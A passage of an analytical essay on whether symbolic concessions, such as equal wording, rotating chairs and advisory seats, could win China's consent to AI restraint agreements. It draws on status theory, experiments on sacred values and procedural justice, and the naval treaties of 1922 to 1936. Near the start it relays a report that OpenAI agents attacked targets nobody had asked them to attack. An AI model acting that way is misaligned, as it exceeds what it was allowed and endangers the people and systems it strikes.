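# Recognition without capability: symbolic concessions in AI restraint agreements

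## What would it mean to recognise a state without giving it capability?

A symbolic concession raises a state's standing in a negotiation without adding to its material strength. For at least a century, treaty-makers have offered concessions such as identical wording for every party, a turn as chair, and founding membership. The recipient was often behind in whatever the treaty would limit, which gave it a particular reason to refuse the treaty. A limit on warships or warheads can make a weaker state safer while also making its inferior position legally binding. Advanced AI now raises the same problem between the United States and China.

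The problem came into the open on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits on pace agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. But Amodei wanted China to stay behind meanwhile. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls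 for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him on keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

A Reuters reporter raised the essay at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's press conference on 14 September 2026. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*). He mentioned neither chips nor China's rank.

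State media had been blunter the day before. The Global Times, a newspaper under the Communist Party's People's Daily, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU.* (2026) summarises the editorial as saying that Amodei wanted to strangle Chinese development first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. The editorial also accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). A few days later, Qi (2026) reported similar views from Chinese experts in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. One, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, thought that American firms wanted everyone else to slow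 down because staying ahead was getting harder, and that none of them would really slow down themselves.

Nobody had offered China an AI treaty, so the commentary was not a refusal of one. Amodei speaks for a company, and President Trump had dismissed the slowdown on the Sunday. The commentary does show two grievances that usually occur together, one about chips and the other about status. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) puts status at the centre, arguing that Beijing wants an equal seat where states set AI standards. If the seat matters in its own right, a leading state could offer it and keep the chips, but the offer is worth very little if the seat is only a proxy for the chips.

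### Rank, recognition and capability

Status is a state's rank in the eyes of other states, as distinct from its material strength. Recognition is any act by which other states treat it as holding the rank it claims. Capability is what a state needs to build advanced AI: chips, computing power ("compute"), model weights, data, skilled people and know-how. Model weights are the numbers a system acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has copied the system.

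In a restraint agreement, states limit the development or use of a technology, here advanced AI. The leading power is the state ahead in that technology, and the trailing power is a capable state behind it whose consent matters. An agreement on frontier AI could hardly survive without China, but it can survive without a country that has no prospect of building frontier models, even if that country has strong views about them.

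China does not trail far on model performance. The 2026 Stanford AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Qi in the Global Times. That figure is second-hand, and the newspaper has an interest in a small gap, but Qi also quotes the American bank JPMorgan, which placed this summer's Chinese open-weight models "close to the US capability frontier" while judging that the United States still leads. The gap in compute looks larger. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies with "a substantial lead in compute", though Anthropic campaigns for export controls and so has the opposite interest.

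Both claims can be true. An agreement that froze each side's model performance at its present level would preserve something near parity, while one that froze computing power would preserve whatever lead the Americans now have in chips. The choice of measure therefore determines how much inferiority the trailing power has to formally accept, even before the two sides discuss symbolic concessions.

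### Open or closed, fair or unfair

Rohan Mukherjee, who studies international relations at the London School of Economics, explains why a state might accept a worse material bargain for the sake of standing. In his book *Ascending Order* (2022), he calls his explanation institutional status theory. He assumes that rising powers want wealth and security, as other states do, but also want the great powers to recognise them as equals. Because the great powers manage the international order through institutions, a rising power judges its standing by how those institutions treat it, and it looks at two features in particular.

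Openness is the ease with which a newcomer can become a leader of the institution. In LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* he contrasts the UN Security Council, which admits no new permanent members with a veto, with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose rules tie votes to economic weight. Procedural fairness is the absence of bias against the rising power relative to the great-power club. By that measure the UN General Assembly, with one vote per country, is fairer than the Security Council. Each of the four combinations leads to a different prediction:

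| Leadership | Procedures | What the rising power does |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Fair | Cooperates, even under rules that cost it materially |
| Closed | Fair | Presses to widen the criteria for leadership |
| Open | Unfair | Presses to reframe the rules so that it stands on an equal footing |
| Closed | Unfair | Challenges the institution, by breaking its rules or leaving |

When leadership is open to a state and the procedures are fair, the state can earn equality through good conduct, so it may accept rules that hurt it in order to gain standing. Mukherjee reads Japan's acceptance of naval limits in 1922 this way. When leadership is closed and the procedures are biased, good conduct earns nothing, and the state can assert its rank only through defiance. When only one of the two conditions holds, the state works from within to secure the other.

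Mukherjee's example of defiance is the United States. In the early nineteenth century it was a rising power that wanted Britain and France to treat it as a peer, and it proposed a treaty on warfare at sea, partly to earn credit as a maker of international law. The Europeans rebuffed it. In the Declaration of Paris of 1856, Britain and France adopted the principles the Americans had called for but added a ban on privateering, the licensing of private ships to attack enemy trade. The United States refused to sign. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022), which relays Mukherjee's account, describes a sense of betrayal and adds that signing would have been in America's interest. It also notes that the United States had a small navy and that private vessels were its only realistic route to sea power. Even a government with no interest in rank might have refused to sign for that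 reason alone.

Mukherjee applies the same scheme to China and present-day institutions. Beijing cooperates in the Security Council, the World Trade Organization, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the G20, seeks reform in the IMF, the World Bank and the UN climate framework, and challenges human rights bodies that it sees as closed to its leadership and biased against it. The sorting is plausible, but some of the ratings conflict with Mukherjee's own examples. He uses the Security Council to illustrate a closed institution, yet here he classes it as open and fair, presumably because China already holds a permanent seat. He uses the IMF to illustrate openness, yet here he rates it as only partly open or fair. Mukherjee says that the ratings reflect China's perspective, which is reasonable, but they need to be made before looking at how China behaves in an institution, because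 an analyst who rates it afterwards can make the theory fit almost anything.

One of his observations applies fairly well to AI. Established powers tell rising ones to act responsibly and promise membership afterwards, while rising powers answer that without membership they have no reason to defend the order. Amodei's plan has a similar sequence, in which the democracies settle the pace among themselves before they turn to China, although he allows that the steps need not come in strict order. The terms had not changed by November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

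### Ward's objections and the security reading

Steven Ward, reviewing *Ascending Order* in the journal Perspectives on Politics, praises the archival work but doubts the theory, starting with its psychology. Mukherjee builds on social identity theory, which describes how people cope with belonging to a low-status group. They may leave for a better group (mobility), try to outdo the higher group on a measure that both value (competition), or reinterpret what counts (creativity). Mukherjee treats cooperating with an institution as mobility, and breaking its rules or walking out as competition. Ward checked the psychologists Mukherjee cites in support and found that they meant something else.

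The difference in meaning affects whether recognition can substitute for capability. On the original meaning, if China felt slighted, it would compete by building better models, whatever it did about treaties. It might also respond creatively by insisting that price and openness matter more than capability, which are roughly the terms on which JPMorgan sees Chinese firms competing. If states seek status mainly through the technology itself, a seat on a committee is a poor substitute for it.

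Ward also objects that status depends on recognition by others, and that Mukherjee never shows that defiance brings such recognition. A state that walks out may end up isolated. Mukherjee writes that India's 1974 nuclear explosion "restored its status", but Ward finds no evidence in Mukherjee's account that other states treated India differently afterwards.

The objection to the theory that matters most for symbolic concessions is that it treats each state as a single rational actor, ignoring domestic politics. In Mukherjee's own chapter on Japan, growing evidence that the Western powers would not treat the country as an equal strengthened right-wing groups and militarists against the moderates. Ward finds this account persuasive but points out that the theory cannot account for it. If Ward is right, a successful symbolic concession works by giving one faction something to show another, and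 it can lose its value when the government changes.

A simpler view is that security and wealth drive states, even when they talk about rank. On this view, Japan accepted limits on its fleet in 1922 because they also bound the American fleet it feared. The quarrel between the United States and China over AI can be explained just as easily this way. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each side wants to make sure the other cannot hold a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei's earlier writing by invoking the security dilemma, in which one nation's defensive steps look like aggression to another and set off an arms race, even if neither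 cares about prestige.

The two accounts differ on whether an equal role in making the rules would move Beijing while export controls stay in place. It should if Beijing mainly cares about its rank, but if Beijing mainly cares about the chip chokepoint, no such role will help until it can get the chips. Beijing more likely has both motives, in which case the useful question is how far symbolic concessions can meet its demands.

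A third motive is a sense of injustice. The review *Ascending Order* (Cambridge University Press for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, 2023) points out that the rising powers in all three of Mukherjee's historical cases also thought the institutions were unjust. India, which refused to join the NPT, is the clearest case, because critics of that treaty spoke of "nuclear apartheid". A state that wants rank will accept a privileged seat, but one that objects to the privilege would see the offer as a bribe and might refuse it.

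### Six ways to offer standing

Six devices recur in the diplomatic record, and each has some counterpart in current proposals for AI.

- Identical obligations bind every party in the same words, whatever their effect on each, so that the text ranks nobody.
- Shared or rotating chairs give the trailing power a turn at leading the body, as China will lead the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2027.
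- Founding membership makes a state one of the authors of an institution instead of a late applicant to it; 29 countries signed up on those terms to China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*.
- Seats on scientific panels let a state's experts help write the assessments of risk on which later rules rest.
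- Differentiated responsibilities, a principle from environmental law, set a common goal and give each party duties that reflect its history and means.
- Joint research institutions put scientists from rival states to work under one roof and one name.

Mukherjee's two features, openness and fairness, help to distinguish these devices. Chairs and founding seats make an institution more open. Identical obligations and differentiated responsibilities both bear on fairness, but they rest on different ideas of what is fair. His scheme implies that a leading power offering only openness or only fairness should expect demands for the other. States given equal rules but shut out of the leadership would call for seats, and states given seats under one-sided rules would call for those rules to be rewritten. Mukherjee also warns that status is scarce because a bigger club carries less prestige, which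 is a problem for any device that gives everyone the same honour.

Some of the six are more likely than others to transfer capability along with recognition. A rule worded the same way for all parties transfers no capability. A joint laboratory is hard to run without people learning from each other, and a scientific panel may need facts about frontier systems that a company would rather keep private. An offer can also fail because it concedes too little, when the recipient judges that neither its treatment nor its influence would change.

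### What would count as evidence

A state that receives an honour and then signs a treaty may have signed for other reasons. Four questions help to establish whether the honour led it to sign.

Whether a state asked for a symbolic concession helps show how much the state valued it. A government that spent months demanding equal wording has shown that it valued the wording, but accepting a rotating chair because somebody proposed it is very little evidence that a government valued the chair.

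Did the state's position change after it received the device? The change has to be specific, such as a withdrawn objection or a lower demand, so warmer language at a summit does not qualify.

One test is whether internal records credit the device. Cables and cabinet minutes are much better evidence than public speeches, because a leader who has conceded on substance has good reason to praise the symbols. For the naval negotiations of 1921–22, Mukherjee could use secret Japanese cables that the American government had intercepted and translated at the time. Outsiders have nothing comparable for the AI diplomacy of 2025 and 2026, so any verdict on a current case has to be weaker.

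Did material terms change at the same time? If money, technology or a security guarantee came with the symbolic concession, the concession may have had no effect. More cases fail on this question than on the other three.

The Declaration of Paris included principles the Americans had asked for, but it also banned privateering, which took away a real military option. We therefore cannot tell from their refusal whether they objected to the slight or the ban.

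A case from November 2026 is less clear-cut than it first looks. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Their governments had agreed in September to open a regular AI dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, disclosed the November agreement to CNBC and said that Washington would go on restricting advanced chips (Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*). So Beijing will agree to some things without free access to chips. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks contained the agreement, and that Washington already allowed some chip sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200. Nothing public ties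 the agreement to a symbolic offer, and an unwritten principle commits neither side to much.

Acceptance can be split into four degrees that demand different things of a state: joining, ratifying, staying in, and bearing burdens. Joining is usually a single public decision by one government, and an honour is worth most at that moment. Ratifying brings in legislatures and rivals who had no part in the ceremony. Later governments must decide repeatedly whether to stay in, often after the honour has lost its value or someone has insulted them over an unrelated matter. Japan joined the naval system in 1922 and later rejected it. Mukherjee traces the turn to a 1924 American immigration law, unrelated to navies, that barred Japanese people on racial grounds. Equal standing may have helped to bring Japan in, but it could not keep Japan in once the same partners had denied that standing elsewhere.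 By Ward's reading, the denial also helped the Japanese politicians who had wanted to leave.

A state can also do the other three without bearing any burden. It may sign, ratify and remain for years under a ceiling higher than anything it could build. It has given up nothing so far, and its behaviour becomes informative only when it reaches the ceiling and has to decide whether to stop.

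## When do people accept a symbolic concession, and when does it backfire?

In real negotiations, a symbolic offer usually comes with money, threats or a change of government, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Experimenters can vary the offer while keeping the rest of the bargain fixed. Their participants were mostly students, with some settlers and refugees, and none were foreign policy leaders. This limits what we can infer about states, but the results show that the same gesture can calm some people and enrage others.

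### Money and recognition in a territorial dispute

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiments closest to treaty-making. The experiments presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Every participant opposed the compromises in the deals, but some treated the issue as a "sacred value", meaning they rejected any trade over it, no matter how much their own people would gain. Among settlers, 46 percent took that view of giving up land, as did 54 percent of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and roughly four in five refugees on the right of return.

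The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a deal: the compromise alone, the compromise plus a material benefit, or the compromise plus a symbolic concession by the other side. Four of the six deals were as follows.

| Who answered | Compromise | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for past wrongs |
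| Students | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Settlers | Give up 99 percent of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their right of return |
| Refugees | Give up the right of return | The United States and the EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

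In the other two deals the material benefit was a life free of war or violence.

As an economist would expect, the added benefit lowered anger and support for violent opposition among participants who opposed the compromise without treating the issue as sacred, but it raised both among the absolutists. This happened whether the benefit was money or the promise of peace. The result for peace matters for restraint agreements because the usual argument for a limit is that it will make everyone safer, and that argument may only provoke a government that regards the limited technology as a matter of right.

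Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust fell to 0.518 times their level without the concession. If 30 in every 100 had reacted that way to the deal alone, about 18 would have done so with the concession added. The odds that a refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack fell by almost the same proportion, and settlers' odds of intense support for violence fell to a quarter. Some of the evidence is weaker. The drop in settlers' average support for violence narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers report no such drop among students.

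People who are less angry about a deal may also still reject it. The symbolic concessions in these experiments brought the recipients no material gain, but they required the other side to give up or acknowledge something that it held sacred itself. Offering a turn in the chair would require no comparable sacrifice from Washington. A closer equivalent in AI would be for the United States to publicly renounce the aim of staying permanently ahead.

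A technology can acquire this kind of value. Scott Atran, quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), writes that his team found the same backfire effect over Iran's right to nuclear capability, an issue that originally had no religious content. There is little sign that Beijing sees frontier AI this way. The Foreign Ministry's September 2026 answer to Amodei, which called for open and inclusive development, reads more like a bargaining position.

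Practical benefits were also popular in a later survey of the same conflict. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025) surveyed representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to measure how they valued 256 possible deals, and found 55 that both publics preferred to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, access to holy sites, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Respondents generally preferred such deals to those that offered an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. Recognition was therefore only one part of a package that people liked for several reasons. The count of 55 also depends on the options in the survey, which, for example, offered freedom of movement either to everyone or to no one.

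### Being heard before the decision, after it, or never

Several of the devices give a state voice, the chance to put its case before a decision is made. *Voice Content* (Menke, 1990) reviews the early research, much of it on courtrooms. Psychologists distinguished control over the decision from control over the process, meaning control over the evidence and arguments that reach the decision-maker. People with some control over the process tended to rate it as fairer, and a fair process made them more satisfied with the same result, even a bad one.

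*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, provides good evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake, and equally good evidence that they value influence more. Students worked towards a target that the experimenter set. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others had no say. Those who commented beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who commented too late still judged it fairer than those with no say did.

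In an experiment by Menke, 104 undergraduates reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They saw the procedure as fairer when their comments could affect the result and when the person in charge behaved considerately. Courteous treatment and real influence would presumably both matter to a state on an advisory body, and a host can offer courtesy without giving up any influence.

Sham consultation is riskier. Robert Folger's *Distributive and Procedural Justice* (1977) varied whether underpaid participants could comment on their pay and whether the pay then improved. The effect of having a say depended on whether the pay improved. Menke also cites Tyler, Rasinski and Spodick (1985), who warn that people may feel more unjustly treated and less satisfied when they can speak but have no control over the decision.

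That seems to contradict the finding that even late comments helped. One plausible explanation is that having a say that changes nothing does harm mainly when people expected it to count. Students who knew the target was already final had no reason to expect influence, but a state that joins a panel expecting to shape its conclusions, and then finds the draft already settled, has good reason to feel deceived. If that is right, a leading power would do better to say plainly that a seat is advisory than to oversell it. People also react especially badly to having no say when somebody else in the same position gets one.

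Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that a fair outcome matters more for people's satisfaction with a particular result, while a fair procedure matters more for how they judge the institution behind it. A state could therefore come to respect an AI body in which it has a proper role and still resent the ceiling the body imposes.

### Letting in a few members of an excluded group

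An institution can also admit a few outsiders and keep the barrier in place for the rest, which psychologists call tokenism. *Responding to Membership in a Disadvantaged Group* (Stephen Wright, Donald Taylor and Fathali Moghaddam, 1990) studied its effect on the people left outside. Participants started in a low-status group and took a test for entry to a privileged one, and the experimenters told them they had failed. Depending on the condition, entry for their group was open to all who qualified, limited by a quota of 30 percent or 2 percent, or closed altogether. Participants could then accept the result, try again through the approved channel, or protest, alone or with others.

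People favoured disruptive collective protest only when entry was completely closed. Even with the 2 percent quota, they turned to acting on their own behalf. In later experiments, the few who got in recognised that the system was unjust to their old group, but they supported only those members who accepted their position or tried to advance individually by the rules.

This result suggests that a leading power could divide the excluded states by offering one of them a seat. But the experiment gave participants no alternative group to join, whereas China can found its own institutions, as it has with its AI cooperation organisation. Participants who won promotion also changed groups, but Beijing could take a seat in an American-led body and continue to lead a rival one.

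Givers may also misjudge their own offers. In *Reactions to tokenism*, women distinguished more sharply than men between a token decision and an equal one when the decision concerned gender. So did people of either sex who scored low on social dominance orientation, a measure of how comfortable someone is with hierarchy between groups. If the same applies to diplomats, American officials might sincerely consider an offer generous while their Chinese counterparts immediately recognise it as a token.

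### Why recipients discount a cheap offer

There is a simple reason to discount such offers that has nothing to do with hurt feelings. Suppose the leading power is one of two types. A sincere one intends to let the trailing power influence decisions, while an insincere one wants its signature and will ignore it afterwards. The trailing power cannot see which type it faces. Let *B* be the value of acceptance to the giver, and let the offer cost a sincere giver *C*ₛ and an insincere giver *C*ᵢ. Making the offer reveals sincerity only if

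*C*ₛ ≤ *B* < *C*ᵢ

The sincere giver then finds the offer worth making, and the insincere one does not.

In an invented example, acceptance is worth 10 to the giver, and the trailing power starts out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the giver is sincere. Offering a chair with no powers lowers the payoff by 1 for sincere and insincere givers alike. Both would offer it, so the offer carries no information and the estimate stays at 40 percent.

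Now suppose the chair controls the agenda and can force the leading power to answer questions in public. This lowers a sincere giver's payoff by only 4, because it expected to listen anyway, but lowers an insincere giver's by 15, because it had planned to avoid those questions. Only the sincere type makes the offer, so the trailing power can be certain which type it faces. If the chair's powers were so broad that they lowered the sincere type's payoff by 12 and the insincere type's by 30, neither type would offer them.

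Real cases will be messier. Suppose half of all insincere governments could evade the chair's questions, which would lower their cost to 6 and lead them to make the offer too. Out of 100 possible givers, 40 sincere ones and 30 insincere ones would now offer the chair, so the trailing power should put the chance of sincerity at 40 in 70, or about 57 percent. That is higher than the 40 percent it started with, but perhaps not high enough to justify a dangerous limit.

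A symbolic concession tells the trailing power whether to trust the giver when it is more of a burden to a giver that intends to break its word. If a grand headquarters costs sincere and insincere givers the same amount, both will pay for it, and the trailing power learns only that the giver wants its signature. The burden can be a loss of freedom of action, so a giver can make a credible offer of standing without handing over chips. But the offer can be less informative if the giver benefits at signing and bears the burden only years later, because a government that expects to be out of office by then may give that burden little weight.

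The signalling test covers only what an offer reveals about intentions, but recipients may also value the words themselves. Ginges and colleagues found that symbolic concessions reduced participants' anger without making them more confident that the deal would be carried out peacefully, so evidence of good faith does not seem to be what calmed them. A concession can therefore have some effect even when it fails the test, particularly if the recipient has demanded exactly those words, but it becomes hollow when the recipient wanted influence and got only the words.

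### From survey respondents to governments

This evidence doesn't show that governments react as undergraduates do. The most serious objection is that governments have more power than the participants had. In the experiments on voice, an authority would decide for the participants, so a hearing was the most they could hope for. A sovereign state can refuse to sign, which gives it more control than any hearing would. Some of the courtroom research that Menke reviews found that bargaining without a third party, the arrangement closest to treaty talks, was the least popular of five ways to settle a dispute. Governments also employ professionals to see through gestures, and survey respondents face no consequences for getting angry.

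Other people's reactions to a symbolic concession matter because leaders depend on them and sometimes share them. Ginges and colleagues point to the 2006 Palestinian election, when Hamas beat Fatah by 44 percent to 41 in the popular vote and took 57 percent of the seats. A concession that moves a few percent of the public can decide whether a leader who favours compromise stays in office. China has no such elections, so a concession would have to affect its leaders through rivalries within the Communist Party and through nationalist opinion, much as it did through the militarists in Ward's reading of the Japanese case.

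Leaders may also have sacred values. Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, describe interviewing leaders in the conflict to compare their responses with their publics'. *What Sustains Wars* quotes one of their interviews, from Damascus in 2009, in which the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad said that he would never accept the existence of Israel. Others made further talks conditional on a verbal concession. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas leader quoted by Ginges and colleagues, wanted Israel to apologise for 1948, after which "we can talk about negotiating" the right of return, so the apology would open the bargaining without settling the substance.

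Researchers who already had a thesis chose these few quotations, which come from a conflict over land and survival. *What Sustains Wars* concedes that groups competing for power and resources may do much cost-benefit calculation. The rivalry over AI looks more like that kind of competition.

In *Bargaining over Weapons*, Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman compared twenty arms control talks, ten bilateral and ten multilateral. They tested whether talks produced more effective results when negotiators followed principles of procedural justice, such as fair representation and openness, or of distributive justice, which concerns how an agreement divides benefits and burdens. *Negotiating effectively*, their companion study of environmental talks, defines effectiveness by the extent of agreement, the time it took and how comprehensive it was.

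Procedural justice had a strong statistical relationship with effectiveness in the bilateral arms talks but no clear one in the multilateral talks. About five negotiations, half of the bilateral cases, largely accounted for the bilateral relationship. Causation could also run the other way, since negotiators who are close to a deal find it easier to treat each other fairly. And ten multilateral cases are too few to show that fairness makes no difference there. Still, the result gives some reason to expect more from fair treatment in direct talks between Washington and Beijing than in a large treaty conference.

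Albin and Druckman's finding makes it hard to dismiss the experiments as irrelevant to states, but it does not justify assuming that the effects would be the same size. For example, we cannot estimate how many concessions a foreign ministry would make from a survey in which angry responses fell by half.

### What the historical cases should show

If the experimental results also apply to governments, they imply several predictions that can be checked against the diplomatic record, subject to the four questions about evidence set out earlier.

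- An honour that costs the leading power the same whether or not it intends to listen should not change the trailing power's position, except where the trailing power had demanded that particular honour. Ceremonial chairs are an obvious place to look.
- A state whose advice is visibly ignored after a promise of influence should be more resentful than a similar state that never had a seat. If it stays just as content, the research on sham consultation is a poor guide to diplomacy.
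- Money should help where a government treats the limited technology as a means to growth, and harden its refusal where it has declared the technology a right. The climate and ozone treaties offer a test of the first half of this claim, and nuclear diplomacy of the second.
- Admitting one or two outsiders should weaken joint opposition among the rest, unless the outsiders can build an institution of their own.
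- Fair procedures should do more to make a state join and remain than to make it bear burdens. A trailing power that stopped building when it reached a ceiling, with a respected role in the institution but no payment or new technology, would be strong evidence that recognition can do the work by itself.

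## Do identical obligations satisfy a state that is behind?

Two governments can obey the same treaty obligation and still end up in very different positions, and a state that is behind will care about its position as well as the terms of the obligation.

Identically worded rules can have very different results. Suppose the leading power owns 10 million advanced AI chips, the trailing power owns 3 million, and they are considering five such rules. A freeze would hold each party at its present level, whereas a common ceiling would set the same maximum for both.

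| Rule | Leader's chips | Follower's chips | Leader's advantage | Immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 | Both stop growing |
| Common ceiling at 10 million | 10 million | 3 million, free to rise to 10 million | 3.3 to 1, falling to 1 to 1 if the follower catches up | Only the leader stops growing |
| Common ceiling at 3 million | 3 million | 3 million | 1 to 1 | The leader scraps 7 million |
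| Equal 20 percent cut | 8 million | 2.4 million | 3.3 to 1 | The leader scraps 2 million, the follower 0.6 million |
| Ban on training runs above a threshold | 10 million | 3 million | 3.3 to 1 in every use that stays legal | Depends on the threshold |

The freeze and the 20 percent cut both preserve the ratio of the leader's chips to the follower's, so either would make the follower's present rank permanent. The leader might still sincerely think the cut generous, because it narrows the gap from 7 million chips to 5.6 million and requires the leader to scrap more than three times as many chips as the follower.

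On the day of signing, a ceiling of 10 million chips looks just like the freeze, because nobody scraps anything. But it stops only the leader from adding more. Suppose that without a treaty the leader would add 3 million chips a year and the follower 1 million. After seven years they would own 31 million and 10 million, whereas under the ceiling they would own 10 million each. The ceiling permits the follower to catch up, which is a material gain, so we could infer little from its signature about whether it valued equal treatment. Export controls could slow the follower and make that permission worth less, but the leader would still have stopped adding chips.

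The effect of the training ban depends on its threshold. Regulators measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit and puts the chip's peak speed at 989 trillion FLOP per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, the leader's whole fleet performs about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and the follower's about 1.2 × 10²¹. In 100 days, they could complete runs of 3.5 × 10²⁸ and 1.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP respectively.

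A threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ would therefore forbid the leader's largest run but none that the follower could carry out. A threshold of 10²⁴, the one in the MIRI draft, would forbid both states' largest runs, since the leader's fleet would pass it in about four minutes and the follower's in about fourteen. Nobody would put every chip into one run, but the ratio between the times is the same for any equal share of the two fleets. Under either threshold, the leader could still do more than three times as many permitted runs as the follower and serve more than three times as many customers.

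### Japan and the naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 openly ranked its parties by how much capital ship tonnage (battleships and battlecruisers) each could have. The United States and Britain could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The limits for the United States, Britain and Japan formed the famous 5:5:3 ratio. Only the limits on individual ships, 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, were the same for every party.

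Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total. Its naval planners believed that this would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific, and that 60 percent would not. Japan accepted 60 percent in exchange for two concessions. It kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the American plan would have scrapped, although the Americans and British then kept or built extra ships to balance it. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, while Japan accepted the same restriction on its outlying islands. An American fleet without strong forward bases would struggle to fight near Japan, so this clause restored some of the security that Japan had lost by accepting the lower ratio.

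According to LSE, Mukherjee thinks that Japan accepted the limits to stay in the "Big Three" with Britain and the United States, and the intercepted cables partly support him. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and above all with the United States. But in the same cable it told them to retreat to 60 percent only if they had to, and to obtain a guarantee about Pacific bases if they did. The navy was also consuming around a third of the state budget, and American shipyards could have outbuilt Japan's in an open race, so a government with no interest in rank might well have taken the deal. Recognition may have made the ratio easier to defend at home, but Tokyo also sought a material concession in return for its consent.

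*Disarmament Discussions 1932-1934*, an official American account, records that the three largest naval powers extended the limits to other types of warship in London in 1930. The treaty allowed Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers and 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers. The United States also agreed to delay its last three heavy cruisers so that Japan would have roughly 70 percent in that class for most of the treaty's life.

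The three powers agreed to the same limit on submarines, 52,700 tons each. Japan's naval staff objected to the equal limit because Japan already had about 78,000 tons of submarines and wanted to keep them. Under the limit, Japan would lose a third of the force it was counting on to wear down an approaching American fleet. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi pushed the treaty through over the naval staff's opposition. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the next year.

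By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit", one total tonnage for all three navies. In the chip example, this is a shared ceiling between 3 and 10 million. Japan wanted the limit as low as possible and wanted to abolish or sharply reduce battleships and aircraft carriers, the ships that could carry a war across the ocean. A high limit would have allowed Japan to build up to the American level, and a low one would have required the Americans and British to scrap much of what they had. Both refused, arguing that their fleets had to cover several oceans and Japan's only one, so equal totals would give Japan control of the western Pacific.

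At the end of 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, after the other powers had again rejected the common limit. Japan asked for equality explicitly and persistently, which is good evidence that the navy valued it, though it is less clear why. In October 1934, the month talks with Japan opened in London, the naval staff asked its designers for a battleship with 18-inch guns, which the treaties forbade. Many officers seem to have wanted the treaties to end, and making a demand the other side was bound to reject was a respectable way to end them.

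### Equality of rights for Germany

Germany obtained the recognition of equality that Japan never got, but this recognition did not entitle it to more weapons. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. According to the opening of the treaty's military clauses, Germany was disarming to make a general limitation of armaments possible. By 1932 the general limitation had not happened, and Germany refused to attend the Disarmament Conference in Geneva until the other powers recognised its equality.

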